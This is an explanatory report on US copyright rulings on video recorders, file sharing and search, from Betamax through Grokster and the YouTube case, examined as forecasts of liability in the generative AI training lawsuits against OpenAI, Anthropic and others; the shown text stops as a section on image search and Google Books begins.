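# Betamax, Google Books, Image Search and Grokster as Forecasts of AI Liability

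## Copyright liability and how a ruling can be judged as a forecast

United States copyright law lets authors control the copying of their work, subject to exceptions that judges apply case by case. Mostly since 2023, authors, newspapers, record labels and film studios have sued the companies that build generative AI, systems that produce text, images or music on request. In *Generative AI*, the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson (2025) counted 56 such suits in the United States by November 2025. The main question in many of them is whether a company that trained a chatbot on books must pay the people who wrote them.

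There is no general answer yet. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and more than a dozen authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on September 19, 2023. The Authors Guild (2026) reported that, almost three years later, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may give when the material facts are not in dispute. By late November 2026, the written arguments were complete but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

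Congress passed the Copyright Act in 1976, long before generative AI, and wrote its main exception, fair use, in general terms. Lawyers therefore argue from how courts treated earlier technologies, but they disagree about how well those rulings predict the next one. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the video recorder, internet search engines and book search among the technologies that courts accommodated over copyright owners' objections. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed before the same judge, argues that two 2025 rulings in favour of AI companies applied a two-decade-old understanding rather than a new rule. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for copyright owners, answered that earlier cases "may be instructive" but do not dictate outcomes, even where the technology is similar.

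### Direct infringement and secondary liability

A person or company that copies a protected work without permission or a legal excuse commits direct infringement. The claim over training is for direct infringement because OpenAI itself made the copies.

Secondary liability is liability for someone else's infringement. Samuelson's example is a user who asks an image generator for a picture of Iron Man at the supermarket. If the user is the infringer, a film studio that wants money from the AI company must show why the company should be liable for what its customer did. Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that liability can depend on what the user typed.

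The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another's infringement. Judges created that liability, in two forms. Vicarious liability falls on a company that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Contributory liability falls on a company that helps or encourages the infringement, and the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) has made it much harder to prove. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers whose connections it knew were being used to pirate music. The Court held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use.

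The suits over video recorders and file-sharing software were about what customers did, whereas Google itself scanned the books for Google Books. A ruling in one line of cases may therefore be little help in predicting rulings in the other.

### The four fair use factors

Fair use is the defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Congress told courts to consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair, but gave no formula for weighing them.

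- **Purpose and character of the use.** Nolo's *Fair use the four factors* contrasts copying a photograph of a painting for scholarly commentary, which would be fair, with putting the same photograph in an advertisement. Courts favour a transformative use, one with a new purpose or character.
- **Nature of the work.** Someone who copies from a tide table has more room than someone who copies from a short story, since copyright protects expression and leaves facts free.
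- **Amount used.** A reviewer may quote a few lines of a novel, and would struggle to justify printing half of it. Courts have nonetheless accepted the copying of entire works where the new purpose needed it.
- **Effect on the market.** The Internet Archive, a digital library, let users read copyrighted books in full and for free. A federal appeals court refused the defence in 2024.

The parties in the chatbot litigation mostly dispute the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. OpenAI argues that it used books to extract statistical patterns of language, and that its models almost never reproduce the text. Its expert found passages from the plaintiffs' books in 0.00007% of a sample of 20 million chats, or about 14 chats. In their brief, the plaintiffs point instead to "a torrent of AI-generated books" that competes with human authors. Under this theory, called market dilution,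 AI output can harm authors by flooding the market even if it copies no particular book. If the theory is good law, OpenAI's evidence that its models rarely reproduce the books is mostly irrelevant to market harm.

The defendant has to prove fair use. OpenAI accepts that burden, but says a copyright owner must first identify a legally protected market that the copying harmed. Kevin Madigan's *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, written from the rightsholders' side, puts the burden on AI companies for each of the four fair use factors.

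### Statutory damages

A copyright owner who wins can ask for either actual losses plus the infringer's profits or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024) sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Because awards are counted by work, a company that copies one novel fifty times owes a single award.

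Juries have wide discretion within the range. The Ninth Circuit's *17.37 Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, lets jurors consider lost revenue, the infringer's profits, and the need to deter and penalise. Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for offering such awards and complain that the law gives little guidance on where in the range an award should fall.

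Statutory damages are multiplied by the number of works infringed, so one million books would come to $750 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 each and $150 billion at the wilful maximum of $150,000. Judge William Alsup found in 2025 that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had downloaded about seven million pirated books, which would come to $5.25 billion at $750 each. The real exposure was smaller, because statutory damages generally require that the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began. The settlement that followed covered a little over 482,000 books, for which statutory damages could have run from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). That is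 roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

Cox shows that such sums may not survive appeal. A jury found that the company had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 per work. An appeals court threw out the amount in 2024, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the remaining ground of liability. Because the possible results differ so widely, anyone who funds, insures or competes with an AI company has good reason to want a forecast.

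### Which rulings bind which courts

Federal cases start in a district court, before a single judge. The loser can appeal to the court of appeals for that region, called a circuit, and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which it seldom does. A Supreme Court ruling binds every court below it. A circuit's ruling binds district courts only in its region. A district judge's ruling binds no other judge, though others may find it persuasive.

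This hierarchy shapes both sides' arguments in the OpenAI litigation. OpenAI relies on two 2025 decisions by district judges in California, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which both held that training on books was fair use on the facts before them. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI in the same court as the authors, wants Judge Stein to apply precedent from the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, which covers New York. However, the Google Books ruling, which OpenAI favors, also came from the Second Circuit. In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects that ruling to guide Judge Stein. The Justice Department also filed a nonbinding brief supporting OpenAI in September 2026.

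On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing AI search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Stein must consider the ruling respectfully but is free to disagree. The case also gives reason for caution about district court rulings, because the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left the fair use question open in 2023 and then decided it against Ross in 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) quotes him as admitting that the issues were "hard under existing precedent".

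In a binding opinion, only the holding, which is what the court had to decide to reach its result, binds later judges. They may ignore everything else, which lawyers call dicta. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote at length that market dilution could defeat fair use in many AI cases, then ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no evidence of it. Sag stresses that the passage is therefore dicta. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor who testified before the Senate, said the same of controversial parts of both California opinions, and disagreed in particular with Judge Alsup's view of pirated books. Yet Anthropic settled rather than go to trial over those pirated books, so a statement that isn't binding can still lead to a large payment.

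A lawyer can also avoid an unwelcome holding by distinguishing it, which means arguing that the facts differ in a way that matters. The Copyright Alliance distinguishes Google Books, the image search cases and several others in turn.

### The older rulings

These are the decisions that people cite most often when they predict how courts will treat AI.

| Ruling | Court and year | Result |
|---|---|---|
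| Betamax (*Sony v. Universal*) | Supreme Court, 1984 | Maker of a home video recorder not liable for customers' copying |
| *Napster* | Ninth Circuit, 2001 | File-sharing service with a central index probably liable for users' copying |
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* | Ninth Circuit, 2003 | Small preview images in a search engine are fair use |
| *Grokster* | Supreme Court, 2005 | File-sharing companies that encourage infringement can be liable |
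| *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* | Ninth Circuit, 2007 | Google's preview images are probably fair use |
| *HathiTrust* | Second Circuit, 2014 | Searchable library of scanned books is fair use |
| Google Books (*Authors Guild v. Google*) | Second Circuit, 2015 | Scanning books for search and short extracts is fair use |

### Who wins, by which rule, and when

An old ruling might predict who wins the next comparable case, which rule the court applies, or when the court decides. These three criteria are this report's own. Courts do not classify precedents this way, and a lawyer who cites Google Books to a judge is asking for a result rather than predicting one.

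Keeping the questions separate is useful because a forecaster can be right on one and badly wrong on another. Someone who predicted from Google Books that AI companies would win on training would have been right in June 2025, when Judges Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for the companies and called the use highly transformative. But the judges disagreed on the rule. Samuelson explains that Judge Alsup saw no relevant harm in new books that do not copy old ones, while Judge Chhabria thought such competition could decide future cases. Judge Alsup also held the pirated copies unfair, whereas Judge Chhabria did not think the piracy changed the result. Anthropic won on training but ended up paying $1.5 billion over where it got the books, which the prediction did not cover.

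The length of the Betamax case is at most a point of comparison for how long a suit over chatbots will take, because the opinion contains no estimate of that.

Testing a ruling as a forecast requires writing down the prediction as someone could have stated it before the later case, along with the result that would count as a miss. In 1984, a fair reading of *Betamax* would have been that a company that sells a product with substantial lawful uses will not be liable for what its customers copy. *Grokster* counts against that prediction. After 2005, it is easy to say that *Betamax* only ever protected sellers who did not encourage infringement, but this amended version fits both cases because its author already knew the outcome of *Grokster*.

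Supreme Court justices also disagree about what the earlier rulings meant. In *Cox* (2026), all nine agreed that the internet provider should win, but seven read Betamax (1984) and *Grokster* (2005) as allowing only two routes to contributory liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that *Grokster* had expressly left other routes open, and that the Court should follow what those cases said, "not what the majority might wish they had said". A forecaster who takes the meaning of the earlier rulings from the *Cox* opinion is therefore relying on hindsight.

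Choosing examples after the outcomes are known is similarly misleading. OpenAI's brief quotes five warnings from copyright owners, including one that book scanning would "decimate" literary markets, all from disputes in which courts later found fair use. The brief names two services that lost, but it quotes no warnings from those cases. Its examples therefore don't show how often such warnings prove wrong. Samuelson's fuller tally includes failed challenges to video recorders and MP3 players as well as successful ones to Napster and Grokster.

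Some statistics have a subtler version of the fault. Madigan cites a study by Jiarui Liu of fair use decisions from before 2023, in which courts that found a use transformative also found it fair 94% of the time. The court makes both findings in the same opinion, so the figure helps predict a ruling only if we already know how the judge will label the use. With a new technology, that label is usually what the parties are fighting about.

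A usable prediction from Google Books, dated 2015, might be that a company copying whole books to build a tool, and showing the public no substantial part of them, will win on fair use. Such a prediction can fail, since Ross showed users judicial opinions rather than Westlaw's summaries and still lost. No one should have been certain of it, because the Second Circuit wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". Where forecasters did attach probabilities, the Brier score can grade them by the squared difference between probability and outcome. Their scores can then be compared with the score from simply forecasting the base rate, which is how often that outcome occurred in comparable past cases.

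## Video recorders and file sharing, 1976–2014

Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder, in 1975. On November 11, 1976, three weeks after Congress passed the Copyright Act, Universal Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony for damages and an order against making and selling the machine. They also sued William Griffiths, a Betamax owner and client of Universal's own law firm who had agreed to be sued. As the law professor Jessica Litman explains in *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31* (2015), Universal expected no money from Griffiths, but its lawyers thought they should sue a customer who had infringed if they wanted to hold Sony responsible.

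Nobody had brought such a case before over a device that millions of people used at home. Litman found that in the twenty years Congress spent revising copyright law, no lobbyist had suggested that the makers of photocopiers or tape recorders might be liable for their customers' copying. Members of Congress seem to have assumed that home copying was legal. When one of them asked in 1971 whether a bill to protect sound recordings would stop his son taping music off the radio, a Copyright Office official told him it would not.

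Judge Warren Ferguson ruled for Sony in 1979, after a long trial. He concluded from the history of the statute that copyright owners had no right to control home taping for personal use, and he found that the studios had not proved any harm. The Ninth Circuit reversed in October 1981. It reasoned that any copy Congress had not expressly exempted was an infringement. It held Sony, its advertising agency and the shops that sold the Betamax liable because people bought the machine mainly to make such copies.

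### How close Sony came to losing

Sony got exactly the four votes it needed for a Supreme Court hearing. One came from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose clerk had advised in May 1982 that the Court "might well deny" the request and leave the matter to Congress. Disruptive Competition Project's *The O'Connor Papers*, an account of the files that the Library of Congress opened in 2024, points out that the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Sony would have stood if she had taken that advice. Another vote came from Justice Harry Blackmun, although he wanted Sony to lose and could have had that result by voting against the hearing.

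The justices heard argument on January 18, 1983, and when they met to vote three days later, a majority favoured the studios. *Justice Blackmun and Sony* (2005), a post on copyright scholar William Patry's blog based on the justices' letters, puts the vote at six to three. O'Connor was in the majority. Before the argument she had written on her clerk's memo, "Home use is simply not a productive use". Blackmun, who shared that view, took on writing the opinion.

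Justice John Paul Stevens began trying to persuade his colleagues within days. In a letter of January 24, he warned that statutory damages, even at the $200 minimum for innocent infringers, would expose viewers and manufacturers to "truly staggering liability". About five million American households owned a video recorder by then, according to Samuelson. Stevens wanted the Court to exempt all home copying for personal use. He never won a majority for that exemption, but Justice Lewis Powell replied that one of his arguments "was new to me" and made the case harder.

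The majority broke up in June, when the drafts circulated. A justice whom Patry does not name, evidently O'Connor, objected to the way Blackmun treated the trial judge's finding of no harm. She then suggested borrowing a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods. Blackmun offered some changes but would not adopt the patent rule "lock, stock, and barrel". On June 28 he wrote to her that "Five votes are not that important to me", and he lost her vote. The term was nearly over, so the Court ordered a second argument for October. When it ruled on January 17, 1984, Stevens wrote for a majority of five and Blackmun turned his draft into the dissent.

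Someone who heard the justices vote in January 1983 would therefore have predicted the wrong winner. The rule would have been even harder to predict, since Stevens himself had argued for a different one and O'Connor's clerk had called Sony's reliance on patent law "bizarre". Peter Menell and David Nimmer (2007), in *Legal Realism in Action*, describe the outcome as a compromise that had little basis in the text or history of the Copyright Act. They think Sony deserved to win, but under ordinary tort principles, because no reasonable alternative design would have prevented infringement without sacrificing many lawful uses.

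### The two holdings

The first holding in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) is the staple-article rule. Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, so the studios' case rested on the claim that Sony sold a machine knowing that some buyers would use it to infringe. Justice Stevens found no copyright precedent for liability on that basis and borrowed the rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company that sells a "staple article", a product with substantial lawful uses, is not liable when a buyer uses it to infringe a patent. Otherwise the patent owner would gain control over a product the patent doesn't cover.

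Stevens saw the same danger with the Betamax. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of television programming, but winning the case would have given them power over a machine that people also used to record everyone else's programmes. He held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". He did not say how much lawful use is substantial, because he thought recording programmes at home to watch later was enough by any standard.

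That use was time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch it once later. Part of it was lawful because the copyright owners had no objection. Representatives of the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they did not mind home recording, and sport made up 7.3% of all Betamax use in Sony's survey.

The second holding was that time-shifting is fair use even when the copyright owner objects. Because home taping was not commercial, in Stevens's view the studios had to show that it was likely to hurt them, and they could not. Their own experts had conceded that time-shifting would cause "not a great deal of harm" if viewers did not keep the tapes, and over 80% of the recorder owners in Sony's survey watched at least as much regular television as before. Copying whole programmes did not count much against viewers, since the broadcaster had already invited them to watch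 the whole programme for free. Both sides' surveys found that a substantial number of recorder owners were also building libraries of tapes, but the Court never squarely decided whether that was fair use.

Blackmun and three others answered that fair use exists for people who make something new, such as a scholar who quotes an earlier scholar. In their view, someone who copies a film for their own convenience adds nothing for the public and can be expected to pay.

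In the fair use part of the Betamax opinion, Stevens had also written that every commercial use is presumptively unfair. The Court relied on that sentence in 1985, when it ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had quoted about 300 words of Gerald Ford's forthcoming memoir. Litman describes how biographers, parodists and news organisations then began losing cases they would once have won. In 1994 the Court abandoned the presumption in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a case about a rap parody. A lawyer who used the presumption to forecast commercial cases would have done quite well until then but badly afterwards.

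### Jack Valenti's forecast

Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, made the best-known prediction about the video recorder when he testified before a House subcommittee on April 12, 1982. *Nice Questions Unanswered*, an article on the later *Grokster* case, quotes him as saying that the recorder was "like a great tidal wave just off the shore". He then said it was to film producers what the Boston strangler, a serial killer, was to a woman home alone. Litman adds that a few minutes later Valenti told the subcommittee that he owned a recorder himself and was not worried about being sued.

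Valenti was lobbying for a bill that would put a charge on recorders and blank tapes, most of them Japanese, and pass the money to the film and television industry, according to Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014). A brief by the Congressional Research Service (1984) reported a general consensus that nobody should be forbidden to tape at home. The argument was over payment. Not all the gloomy forecasts came from lobbyists. David Ladd, who ran the Copyright Office, warned the same year that home taping and photocopying would devastate the copyright industries.

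The forecast can be tested fairly well, because the studios never received the protection they said they needed. Between the Ninth Circuit's ruling and the Supreme Court's, Congress held seven hearings and considered nine bills on home recording, but passed none of them. In 1986 a witness told a Senate committee that video recorders would bring the film industry $1.8 billion in cassette business that year (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Menell and Nimmer write that videotape sales and rentals overtook box-office revenue little more than a decade after the ruling.

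Valenti was wrong about the machine, but the justices had not predicted the home video boom either. The money came from prerecorded tapes, whereas the lawsuit was about recording from television, and the majority found only that the studios had not proved any harm. It is also hard to say how much losing the case contributed to the boom. If the studios had won, manufacturers might have sold machines that only played tapes, or paid for a licence. Menell and Nimmer think people would have bought such machines much more slowly.

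In another, less noticed forecast, the clerk who prepared O'Connor for the first argument predicted that Congress would pass a law on home video recording within two years. Congress did not, and the Court's ruling became the lasting rule, although Stevens had presented it as a stopgap until legislators took a fresh look.

### What Congress did instead

Congress did legislate about music, banning commercial record rental in October 1984. Some record shops that year were renting out albums for a few dollars and selling blank cassettes at the same counter. One advertised, "Never, ever buy another record." The film studios wanted similar control over video rental, but gave up because the rental shops had organised by then.

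Digital audio tape came next, and it let people make perfect copies of compact discs. In July 1990 a group of songwriters and music publishers sued Sony to keep the recorders out of the United States. Sony should have won under the wording of *Betamax*, because musicians and professional studios had plenty of lawful uses for them. Menell and Nimmer agree that Sony had the better argument. But Sony settled in 1991, and Congress turned the settlement into the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

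Under the Act, a digital audio recorder must contain a control that allows copies of an original but blocks copies of those copies. Manufacturers pay a levy on recorders and blank media, and record companies, performers, songwriters and publishers share the proceeds. In exchange, copyright owners gave up the right to sue people for noncommercial home taping of music. Litman writes that they thought they were giving up little, because *Betamax* had already made such copying presumptively fair. The concession turned out to matter more than the levy. The computer industry had lobbied to keep hard drives out of the Act, so most of the statute did not apply when people began to copy music on computers.

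The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 was a larger bargain. Copyright owners got a ban on selling tools designed mainly to break digital locks, such as the encryption on a film disc. The ban applies even to a tool with substantial lawful uses, so a seller who would be safe under *Betamax* can still be liable under the Act.

In 1995 the Clinton administration argued that online services were strictly liable for their users' infringement. The 1998 Act instead gave them safe harbours for four activities: transmitting material, storing temporary copies of it, hosting it for users, and linking to it. The conditions are strictest for hosting. A host must quickly remove particular material once it knows the material is infringing or receives a proper notice from a copyright owner. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Every service must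 also adopt and reasonably enforce a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Cox, the internet provider in the 2026 Supreme Court case, had failed to meet this condition, as Mass Law Blog recounts in *Sony v. Cox Heads to the Supreme Court*.

Congress took several of these conditions from the law before *Betamax*, when liability depended on knowledge, control and profit. It did not include a test of whether a service was capable of substantial lawful use. Anyone who used *Betamax* in 1984 to predict how Congress would handle later copying technologies would have been wrong in both 1992 and 1998.

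The staple-article rule rarely protected defendants in court either. Menell and Nimmer found only one reported decision between 1984 and 2000 in which it had. In that case, decided in 1988, Quaid Software won the right to sell a program that unlocked copy-protected disks so that their owners could make backups. The 1998 Act later prohibited such products. The defendants who lost included a copy shop that duplicated cassettes for its customers, a company that sold chips for decoding pay television, and a man who supplied counterfeiters with blank tapes timed to their specifications.

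This record makes the rule look weaker than it was, because it omits the suits that the rule deterred. The record company RCA sued the copy shop and won, but it did not sue the manufacturer of the shop's cassette-copying machine, and Menell and Nimmer have no doubt that *Betamax* was the reason. Makers of general-purpose equipment seldom ended up in court, so a base rate taken from those that did would mostly describe companies that had done more than sell a machine.

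### Napster

Napster, released in 1999, was free software for swapping music. It scanned a user's hard drive for songs and sent the file names to Napster's central server. Another user could search that list and download a song straight from the first user's computer. The music never passed through Napster's machines, so Napster was not copying anything itself. Around 75 million people used it during its short life. When the record companies sued, Napster relied on *Betamax*, pointing to public-domain music and to new artists who wanted their songs shared.

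Judge Marilyn Patel rejected Napster's *Betamax* defence in 2000. She thought that Napster's main function was to help people copy the songs of established artists, and that *Betamax* did not apply to an integrated system that the company itself supervised. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of her ruling but said she should have considered what the system was capable of, not just how people were using it. Because the system was capable of substantial lawful use, the court would not hold Napster liable merely for designing it.

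Napster lost anyway, because it also ran the system. Sony's involvement with a customer ended at the sale, whereas Napster kept an index of the files its users offered and helped them find those files. After this ruling, the staple-article rule gave more protection to a company that sold a product than to one that operated a service. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, so there was no trial, but Napster shut down its service later that year and went bankrupt in 2002.

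### Grokster

The next developers, Grokster and StreamCast, removed the index. Their programs, including StreamCast's Morpheus, let users' computers search one another directly. If either company had shut down, its users could have kept swapping files.

Lawyers were advising developers to build software this way. In December 2003 Fred von Lohmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a guide for file-sharing companies. Menell and Nimmer quote it at length. Von Lohmann, who represented one of the *Grokster* defendants, told developers to build "plausible deniability" into their products, to leave their users alone after the download, and to split functions such as search and security among separate companies. He suggested that Sony might have lost *Betamax* if it had also sold the blank tapes, distributed the television guides and sponsored swap meets. The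 guide was in effect a forecast of court decisions, based on *Betamax* and *Napster*, and companies were designing software around such forecasts.

Betamax looked like a good forecast for a while. Stephen Wilson, a federal judge in Los Angeles, ruled for Grokster and StreamCast in 2003, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in August 2004. Both courts held that the software had substantial lawful uses and that the companies did not know about particular infringements when they could have stopped them. The one discouraging sign was the Seventh Circuit's 2003 ruling against Aimster, a service that let people swap files through AOL's instant messenger. That court refused to accept that a theoretical possibility of lawful use was enough to avoid liability.

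On June 27, 2005, all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice David Souter wrote that *Betamax* stops a court from inferring bad intent from the mere sale of a product that can be used to infringe, but does not protect a seller when there is other evidence of intent. A company that distributes a product to promote infringement, and shows that aim by what it says or does, is liable for the resulting infringement. This basis for liability is called inducement, and it too has a counterpart in patent law.

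Souter found three kinds of evidence against the two companies. They had tried to attract Napster's former users, they had made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, and they sold advertising, which earned them more as use of the software increased. He said that neither the lack of a filter nor the advertising would have been enough alone. The Court sent the case back. Grokster settled and closed that November. In 2006, Judge Wilson, who had originally ruled in StreamCast's favour, ruled against it.

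The justices had agreed to decide Grokster on inducement partly because it let them avoid deciding how much lawful use is "substantial". Six of them discussed that question in separate opinions and split three to three.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Anthony Kennedy, thought the companies might also be liable under *Betamax*. The trial judge in *Betamax* had made detailed findings about lawful recording. Grokster and StreamCast had offered mostly anecdotes about lawful use, and there was evidence that the overwhelming majority of the files were infringing. Ginsburg would have let the case go forward on this ground too.

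Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Stevens and O'Connor, thought the software passed the *Betamax* test. About 10% of the files on the networks appeared to be lawful, which he compared with the roughly 9% of recording that had been authorised in *Betamax*. He argued that the word "capable" in the test also required courts to consider a technology's possible future uses. He valued the rule because inventors could tell in advance whether they would be liable, and he wanted strong evidence of harm before anyone tightened it.

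The three justices who remained from 1984 took the same sides as before. Stevens and O'Connor, who had been in the five-justice *Betamax* majority, joined Breyer, while Rehnquist, who had dissented, joined Ginsburg. Since justices who had decided the case disagreed about its meaning twenty-one years later, an outside forecaster had little reason to be confident. The Court did not return to the subject until *Cox* in 2026.

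### LimeWire, Fung and YouTube

On the day of the *Grokster* ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that inducement liability would lead to a new round of lawsuits against technology companies. Samuelson says that plaintiffs in the major cases expected judges to read the 1998 safe harbours narrowly because internet companies had shown contempt for copyright. Lawsuits over the next nine years tested how far *Grokster* reached.

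Courts easily applied Grokster's inducement rule to other file-sharing companies. In May 2010 Judge Kimba Wood in New York held that LimeWire, then among the most popular file-sharing programs, had induced infringement. Her reasons closely followed Justice Souter's in Grokster. The company had courted former Napster users, depended on infringement for its revenue, and done little to limit it. She granted summary judgment on inducement but denied it on the record companies' claim that LimeWire had materially contributed to infringement, because the parties still disputed whether the program was capable of substantial lawful use. LimeWire settled in 2011 for $105 million.

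Gary Fung ran isoHunt, a website that helped people find files to download through BitTorrent, a file-sharing method no single company controls. He argued that *Grokster* applied only to products and that he offered a service. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in March 2013 and upheld a summary judgment against him. Among other things, his site had invited users to upload links to the highest-grossing films then in cinemas. He also failed to qualify for the safe harbours. He closed the site later that year.

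Those results were not hard to predict from *Grokster*, since both defendants had behaved much like the companies that lost in 2005. The YouTube case was harder to predict. Viacom, the owner of MTV and Paramount Pictures, sued YouTube in March 2007 for more than $1 billion. Viacom had internal emails suggesting that YouTube's founders knew the site was full of pirated clips and wanted the traffic, and it argued that the case was like *Grokster*.

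Judge Louis Stanton ruled for YouTube in 2010. YouTube had removed clips when copyright owners asked it to, and he held that a company did not lose its safe harbour just because it was generally aware of piracy. In 2012 the Second Circuit agreed that a host must know about specific infringing material to lose that protection. But it sent the case back because a jury might find that YouTube had known about some of the clips or had deliberately avoided finding out. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in March 2014 while a second appeal was pending.

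Anyone extrapolating from *Grokster* alone would have thought Viacom had a strong case against YouTube. Viacom lost because of the safe harbours Congress passed in 1998, which Souter had no occasion to apply in *Grokster*. Forecasters could have avoided this mistake, since the safe harbours became law seven years before *Grokster*.

### Did the rulings chill investment?

Technology companies and their lawyers also predicted that holding developers liable would deter investors and keep products people would have wanted off the market. This prediction is much harder to check, because nobody can count products that were never released.

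Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. The abstract on Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)* calls the *Napster* injunction ideal for a "natural experiment" because it was the first to shut down a file-sharing service. *Copyright and Innovation* (2012), on Michael Geist's blog, lists five losses Carrier attributed to *Napster* and the litigation around it: innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing and "magic".

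In *Copyright and Innovation*, a later reply to his critics, Carrier (2013) recalls from his interviews one company that could block nearly all the files the labels complained about and still received an ultimatum, and another that had offered the labels a blank cheque. Interviewees from both industries said that a win for Napster would have forced the labels to negotiate, whereas the labels' victory encouraged them to keep suing. This view carries some weight coming from the labels' side, where the interviewees included Hilary Rosen, who had led the Recording Industry Association of America during the *Napster* case.

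This falls short of a natural experiment because Carrier had no comparison group, such as investment in a similar industry that the ruling did not affect. Internet shares had begun to collapse in March 2000, four months before Judge Patel's injunction, so funding for music start-ups would probably have mostly disappeared whatever she decided. The interviewees were also describing events of about a decade earlier, and founders have a reason to blame a lawsuit when their company fails. Carrier sent all 31 the quotations he planned to use, and 28 confirmed them or suggested small changes, but this establishes only what they said. He accepts that nobody can know exactly which innovations were lost.

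Steven Marks of the Recording Industry Association of America replied in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth* that there was vigorous licensing and heavy investment in digital music in the years after *Napster*. Carrier answers that many of these services grew up in spite of the labels, which had sued the maker of an early MP3 player and several online music lockers. A largely favourable review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work, notes that a sceptic might raise the SlingBox, which let people watch their home television over the internet, and Cablevision's remote recorder, which stored customers' recordings on the company's own equipment.

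The study is decent evidence that the labels' lawsuits ruined particular companies, but weak evidence about investment as a whole. It provides no evidence about *Grokster*, because the interviews concerned *Napster*. Google's purchase of YouTube counts against the bleaker predictions for 2005. Google paid $1.65 billion sixteen months after *Grokster*, when everyone in the business knew that the site was full of unlicensed clips.

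### What a careful reader would have predicted

In 1999, before the record companies sued Napster, someone relying only on the *Betamax* opinion could have made the simple prediction that substantial lawful uses protect a company from liability. That prediction would have failed well before *Grokster*, because Napster had such uses and still lost.

A more careful reader of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1984 opinion would have made the narrower prediction that a company that only sells a device will win, while one that stays involved in the copying is in danger. Stevens stressed that Sony's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale. He distinguished the case from earlier ones in which the defendant had an "ongoing relationship" with the infringer and could control the use of the work. He was also writing about people who taped programmes to watch at home, whereas Napster's users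 gave copies to strangers. The prediction was right about who would win and roughly right about the rule.

By the autumn of 2004 the same method pointed the other way. Grokster and StreamCast had given up the central index that made Napster liable, and a trial judge and a unanimous appeals panel had applied *Betamax* in their favour, though the Aimster ruling gave some reason for doubt. A reader who gave the companies a 70% chance in the Supreme Court would have seemed sensible. They lost unanimously, so that forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The reader would have been right to expect the staple-article rule to survive, but the rule no longer decided the case.

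In the 1984 opinion, Stevens recorded the trial judge's finding that Sony's advertisements had not encouraged any of the copying in evidence. He would have had little reason to mention this if encouragement made no difference. He also noted that patent law separately punishes anyone who "actively induces infringement". From these passages, a reader could have predicted that Grokster would win unless the studios could show that it had encouraged its users to infringe.

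In his guide of December 2003, von Lohmann had already warned developers that if they promoted their products for infringement, "you're asking for trouble". The film studios and record companies had also put evidence of such promotion, including the plans to recruit Napster's users, before the trial court. Anyone making a good forecast in 2004 therefore had to read the evidence in the case as well as the precedent.

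## Image search and Google Books, 1999–2024

Unlike Sony or Grokster, a search engine company does the copying itself, usually without permission. It has to copy material to make it searchable, so it needs fair use or another defense. When photographers began suing in 1999, no appeals court had decided whether fair use covered search engines.

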